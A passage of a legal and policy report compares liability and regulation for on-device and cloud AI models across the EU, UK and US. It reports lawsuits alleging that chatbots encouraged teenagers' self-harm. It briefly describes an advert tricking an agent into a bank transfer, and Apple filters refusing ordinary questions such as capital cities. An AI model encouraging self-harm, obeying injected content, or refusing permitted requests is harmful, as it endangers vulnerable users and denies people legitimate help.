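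Child-protection groups also want companies to look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. A list of known images doesn't include a picture that someone has just taken or made with AI, and detecting a grooming conversation may be the last chance to prevent the abuse. Searching only suspects' accounts would miss offenders nobody suspects yet. In December 2025 the children's rights network Eurochild quoted a coalition that wants a permanent legal basis in the EU for voluntary detection of all these forms of abuse.

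Security researchers object mainly to the scanning mechanism. A phone that compares photos with a list of hashes could detect a banned political cartoon just as well if its hash were on the list, and owners can't check what the hashes stand for. A government that couldn't make Apple build a scanner might still make it add entries to an existing scanner's list. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a digest of the EU debate, reports that a group of leading cryptographers and security researchers concluded in 2021 that client-side scanning is in effect bulk interception, spread across everybody's devices.

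They also doubt that scanning would catch the right people. Offenders can alter their pictures or move to an app without a scanner, while everyone else stays under surveillance. Software that looks for new images or grooming has to make a judgement instead of finding a match, so it makes more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 of a billion innocent photos, strangers could end up reviewing 100,000 of them, including pictures of a child's rash that a parent took for a doctor. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the EU's current plans, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. (Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against them.)

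The child-protection case is strongest for known images, where false alarms are rare. Apple planned to use only hashes that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. That would have made it hard for one government to add a cartoon to the list, though a later law could have removed the safeguard. False alarms are a much bigger problem for new images and grooming, and careful control of a list can't fix that.

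### The EU's proposed regulation

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have covered encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the duty to scan in favour of voluntary scanning. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) called this change indirect pressure on companies. Negotiators have since provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the regulation, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). If that holds, the regulation would probably not require or authorise client-side scanning of encrypted messages. An interim law lets companies keep scanning unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

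The remaining dispute is about how far voluntary scanning may go. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to scan for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable. The European Parliament wants to allow monitoring only of specific users and only with a judge's permission (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). A sixth round of talks in September ended without a deal on scanning private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but they were still divided on important points on 2 December (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

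These talks concern messages between people more than prompts to an AI model, but a vendor that wanted its on-device model to report dangerous requests would face a harder version of the same problem, because nobody has a list of known bad prompts that would cover most misuse. The phone would have to judge new text, as a grooming detector does, and could easily raise a false alarm over the journal in case (a). Blocking the summary would waste some of its owner's time, but reporting her would also give strangers an account of the crime, including the names of people who never agreed to be in the journal.

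## Who is answerable for what a local model produces

Most laws that make someone pay for harm from an AI model, or punish them for it, apply wherever the model runs. But American constitutional law protects some material people keep at home, and Britain's main online safety law covers only internet services. Liability more often depends on whether a company can still update the model, whether it supplied the model commercially and what it knew about the user.

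### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), start to apply on 9 December 2026. They make manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage from defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to its explanatory notes, called recitals, the same rules apply whether the software is on a device or people use it through the cloud. If a model on a phone and a cloud chatbot recommend the same dangerous dose of a medicine, a person injured by taking it has the same claim in either case.

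It is less clear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In the *KRONE* case (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

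An AI company could argue that a chatbot's advice is no different from advice in a newspaper. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while the software produces it. The recitals support the patient's argument, because they make a manufacturer liable for harm if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse by children. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A usage policy therefore gives a vendor little protection if its model harms a child who ignored the rules.

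### Updates keep a vendor responsible for longer

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates.

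Suppose Apple sends out an update that makes the model on people's phones encourage self-harm. Apple couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the phones were safe when it sold them. It would have a better defence if it had released a fix that the owner hadn't installed.

Control also affects what a manufacturer should have known. A company can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at any point while it controlled the product. If researchers discover a new kind of flaw in 2028, a vendor that still updates its 2027 model can't rely on what scientists knew in 2027.

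These rules create an awkward incentive, because the directive may free a developer that can't recall its model from responsibility for later defects sooner than it frees a vendor that keeps sending updates. Yet being unable to recall a model is a good reason to be more cautious before release. The advantage is limited because it covers only later defects, and a model that could write ransomware on the day of its release already had the flaw. It is also unclear whether the developer of an open-weight model gives up control, since it can still publish a corrected version.

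The recitals also cover products that become unsafe when they lose their internet connection. If a browser switched to a local model with looser filters when the Wi-Fi was turned off, someone injured by one of the model's answers could argue that the browser was defective.

### Free models and people who modify them

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who trains a small model and posts it for free is therefore exempt. Charging for the model or asking for users' personal data in return would end the exemption, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

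The position of large companies is harder to judge. OpenAI gives gpt-oss away under a standard open-source licence, but it is a business, and free supply can count as commercial under the directive. Llama has the further problem that Meta's licence forbids certain uses, while the recitals describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone use, modify and share the software freely.

A company can't avoid liability by building its product on a hobbyist's model. If an app maker puts a hobbyist's free model into a health app and the app injures someone, the app maker can be liable for the model's defects, while the hobbyist is not. If the model came from a commercial developer, the injured person could claim compensation from both companies.

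Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A business that removes a model's refusals and sells the modified model would probably qualify. Someone who removes them for private use would not, though they could still face other claims or criminal charges.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal files. They can't claim if the only harm is financial loss or a breach of privacy.

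The gap for financial losses matters because of AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and that the directive won't change this. If a malicious advert tricks an agent on someone's phone into sending a bank transfer, the victim would have to recover the money through another legal route, such as banking law.

In case (c), to claim under the directive, the classmate would have to show something like a diagnosed psychological injury and a defect in the image generator. A student's humiliating fake wouldn't be enough on its own. In case (d), the company whose network someone breaks into can't claim at all, because the directive compensates only people.

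Refusing to summarise the journal in case (a) wouldn't normally cause damage that the directive covers. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to prefer too many refusals to too few. The exception is a product whose purpose is to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm. If a company sold an app to detect suicidal distress, and its filter blocked the messages the app needed to detect, the filter could make the app defective.

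Location matters more when someone tries to prove a claim. A cloud provider may have a log of the dangerous answer, and a court can order the provider to hand it over. With an on-device model, the only copy may be on the phone, and the injured person may have deleted it. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the injured person still has to show that a defect was likely.

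In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on carelessness, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who favours a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament is divided over this.

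The UK hasn't adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A phone is clearly goods, and its built-in model is arguably part of the phone, but a cloud chatbot may be only a service. British consumers might therefore find it easier to claim for a dangerous answer from a model on their phone than from one in the cloud.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

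American product liability comes mostly from state law, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. The judge also declined, at that stage, to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

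The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company didn't intervene. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing in part that he had broken its terms of use.

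Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and they also describe five private complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced three negligence suits against the company that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

All of these lawsuits concern cloud chatbots. A family could make much the same claim about the design of an on-device model, since a model that encourages self-harm is equally dangerous on a phone. But the allegation about the 377 flagged messages depends on OpenAI having received them. A phone maker that receives no messages has a better argument that it couldn't have known a particular child was at risk.

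OpenAI has made a similar argument about a cloud model. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company said it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument is harder to make when the company's system has already flagged someone, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Monitoring can prevent harm, but it can also give the provider knowledge that a plaintiff can use against the provider in court.

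### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided, so a social network usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. The protection doesn't cover information the service helped to create.

A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its provider will often struggle to argue under Section 230 that the information came from someone else. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

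Whether a model is transforming existing content or generating new content may matter here. The law's definitions mention software that can "digest" or "translate" content. If a model accurately summarises a defamatory newspaper article, its provider can argue that the newspaper supplied the false claim, but that argument fails for any accusation the model adds.

Running a model locally on a phone or laptop could weaken any protection its vendor has under Section 230. To qualify, a service must provide or enable "computer access by multiple users to a computer server", and a model running offline on one laptop doesn't do that. A browser might qualify because it connects people to websites, but that might not protect answers from its built-in model.

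### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed and then supply them under their own name. These duties also apply to providers outside the EU that supply the EU market, and the basic test for applying them is the same whether or not the system runs on a server.

The Act applies to "deployers" of AI, but as adopted in 2024 that term excludes people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Like the GDPR's household exemption, this exclusion covers the journal's owner in cases (a) and (b) but not a therapist at work.

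Open-source AI systems are also largely outside the Act, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules. Developers of open-source general-purpose models can skip some technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the documentation exemption if the model is capable enough to count as a "systemic risk". This partly reflects the case for stricter rules on powerful models that nobody can withdraw once released, but closed models are classified the same way.

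### The ban on fake intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The July 2026 law that delayed some of the Act's deadlines also added this ban (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

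The ban applies to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional agreement in May covered tools built for this purpose and other tools sold without reasonable safety measures. Selling a general image generator without such measures can therefore break the ban even if its developer never meant it to undress anyone.

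*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A cloud provider can use both, but neither is dependable in an open-weight generator running on someone's own computer.

The ban could amount to a stricter rule for open-weight image generators if regulators decide that removable filters are never adequate, but it may do little about local misuse if they accept such filters. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

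Developers of open-weight models may have another defence. The ban covers AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only once it has other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that someone else built the system. That argument would not be available to a company that packages those weights into a laptop app.

In case (c), the ban might apply to the developer of the student's image generator if the picture is sexual. It probably doesn't apply to the student, because the exclusion for private users seems to extend to the ban on use as well. The ban doesn't cover the birthday cartoon or humiliating pictures that aren't sexual or intimate.

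### Offline software and the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates internet services, mainly search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. It covers X because users see each other's posts, including pictures made by Grok. In January 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X over those pictures.

A chatbot that doesn't search the web or show one user's content to another can fall outside the Act, even if it runs in the cloud. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. A rule for internet services would still not cover a model that runs offline.

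The Act can still affect how people get the model. A website where users share models and add-ons is an internet service, and it may have to remove a file if supplying that file is a crime.

Location matters a great deal under this law because the Act's duties, such as assessing risks and removing illegal content, fall on companies that run a service. Nobody is running a service when a student uses an image generator offline. This doesn't mean Parliament thought offline models were safer.

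### What Americans may keep at home

The clearest example of a rule that depends on place comes from American criminal law. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could ban the sale of obscene films but couldn't punish someone merely for having them at home.

The Court limited that protection in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which concerned sexual photographs of real children. It held that Ohio could ban possession of them even at home, because the state was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market, not to control what the owner thought. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children, since making them didn't involve abusing a real child. That ban hadn't been limited to obscene images, and in 2003 Congress passed a narrower one that covers obscene images of children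 even if the children don't exist.

A case about Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, tested the narrower ban. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg installed the program on a personal laptop, used it to make obscene images of children who don't exist, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor. A district judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The other three charges remain.

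The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the laptop had crossed state lines and the software had come from the internet. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. It concluded that "the location—the home" was what mattered in *Stanley*, according to the full opinion in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

The government also argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might encourage abuse, and that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. It added that investigators increasingly can't tell generated images from real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002, and the appeals court considered itself bound by that decision despite "some misgivings".

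Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. They pointed out that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for generated images created demand for real ones to train on, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

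The ruling gives only narrow protection. Someone who makes an image on a laptop has produced it as well as possessed it, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. The appeals court didn't decide whether the Constitution protects someone who makes such an image and never shares it. The ruling also concerns images that don't show a real child. If the classmate in case (c) is under 18 and the student makes a sexual fake from the photo, the picture affects a real child, so *Anderegg* offers the student little help.

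A cloud generator could put its user in a worse legal position than a local one, because the company's server has to send the image to the user, while a local generator sends nothing. In another federal appeals case, *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Counsel Stack), the court rejected a constitutional challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. A prosecutor might bring the same charge against someone who downloads an image from a cloud generator. The court in *Anderegg* didn't decide whether that charge would apply.

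*Stanley* limits the government, not companies. It doesn't give anyone a right to an image generator that will produce whatever they want, so a vendor can refuse these requests whatever machine the model runs on.

### British offences that reach the home

British law has no equivalent of *Stanley*. Possessing an indecent photograph of a child is a crime even at home, and so is possessing a "pseudo-photograph", an image that only appears to be a photograph. The law applies whether the image came from a laptop or a server.

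The UK government went further in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers the custom add-ons that offenders share on dark web forums, but a general image generator isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it.

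This kind of law suits local models because it doesn't depend on anyone monitoring requests. Police who seize a laptop could charge its owner over the tool even if they find no images. They would still need a reason to search the laptop.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also gives adults some protection, by making it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. In case (c), the student could therefore commit a crime by making a sexual fake of a classmate of any age, even if nobody else saw it. American federal law is narrower for adults, because the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such fakes but not those who only make them.

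The attacker in case (d) is breaking the law in both countries. In Britain, the attacker may commit a crime even before the break-in, by making or obtaining a hacking tool with the intention of using it to break in. Using an offline model may make the attacker harder to catch, but it is not a legal defence.

### Do vendors restrict on-device models because of liability?

Some people think companies filter built-in models to avoid lawsuits. This is plausible, because the chatbot cases give companies good reason to worry about answers on self-harm, and phone makers reach many of the children and vulnerable adults who might be injured.

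Liability could also help explain why business customers get more control. The EU directive compensates only individuals, and a business customer can agree by contract to accept other risks. Microsoft explicitly links liability to control in its cloud, where its copyright commitment depends on customers keeping certain filters on.

But liability doesn't explain the differences between devices and servers well. Apple has a looser mode on the phone than on its own servers, Microsoft does the opposite, and EU product liability law treats software the same in both places. Liability also doesn't explain why Apple's filters blocked news articles and questions about capital cities, since correctly naming a capital seems unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit.

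In their instructions to developers, Apple, Google and Microsoft don't give liability as the reason for their on-device filters. The filters might equally be there to protect users or the company's reputation, and some of the false refusals are probably unintentional. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters without internal documents or testimony, so the claim that liability is the motive remains a guess.

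The new EU directive offers a partial test. Apple's filters already vary with the user's language and region. If vendors tighten their filters in the EU after 9 December but not on the same models elsewhere, liability will become a more convincing explanation, although the AI Act's new ban could also be the cause.

The table shows who bears each duty and whether it matters where the model runs.

| Duty or rule | Who bears it | Does location matter? |
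|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Commercial manufacturers, including companies that build a model into a product | No, but the power to send updates extends responsibility, and cloud logs can help prove a claim |
| UK product liability | Producers of goods | Possibly; a model built into a phone is easier to treat as goods |
| US negligence and product claims | The company that designed or supplied the chatbot | Indirectly; a provider that monitors chats may know more about the user |
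| Limits of Section 230 protection | Providers that helped to create the harmful text | Possibly; an offline model is less likely to qualify for protection |
| EU ban on AI tools for fake intimate images | Providers and professional users; probably not private users | No, but safeguards are harder to maintain on a user's own computer |
| UK Online Safety Act | Companies that run covered internet services | Yes; offline use is outside it |
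| US ban on possessing obscene images of children who don't exist | The person who has the images | Yes; *Anderegg* protects possession at home, but not distribution |
| UK offences on child abuse images and tools made to create them | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies them | No |
| Laws against breaking into networks | The attacker | No |
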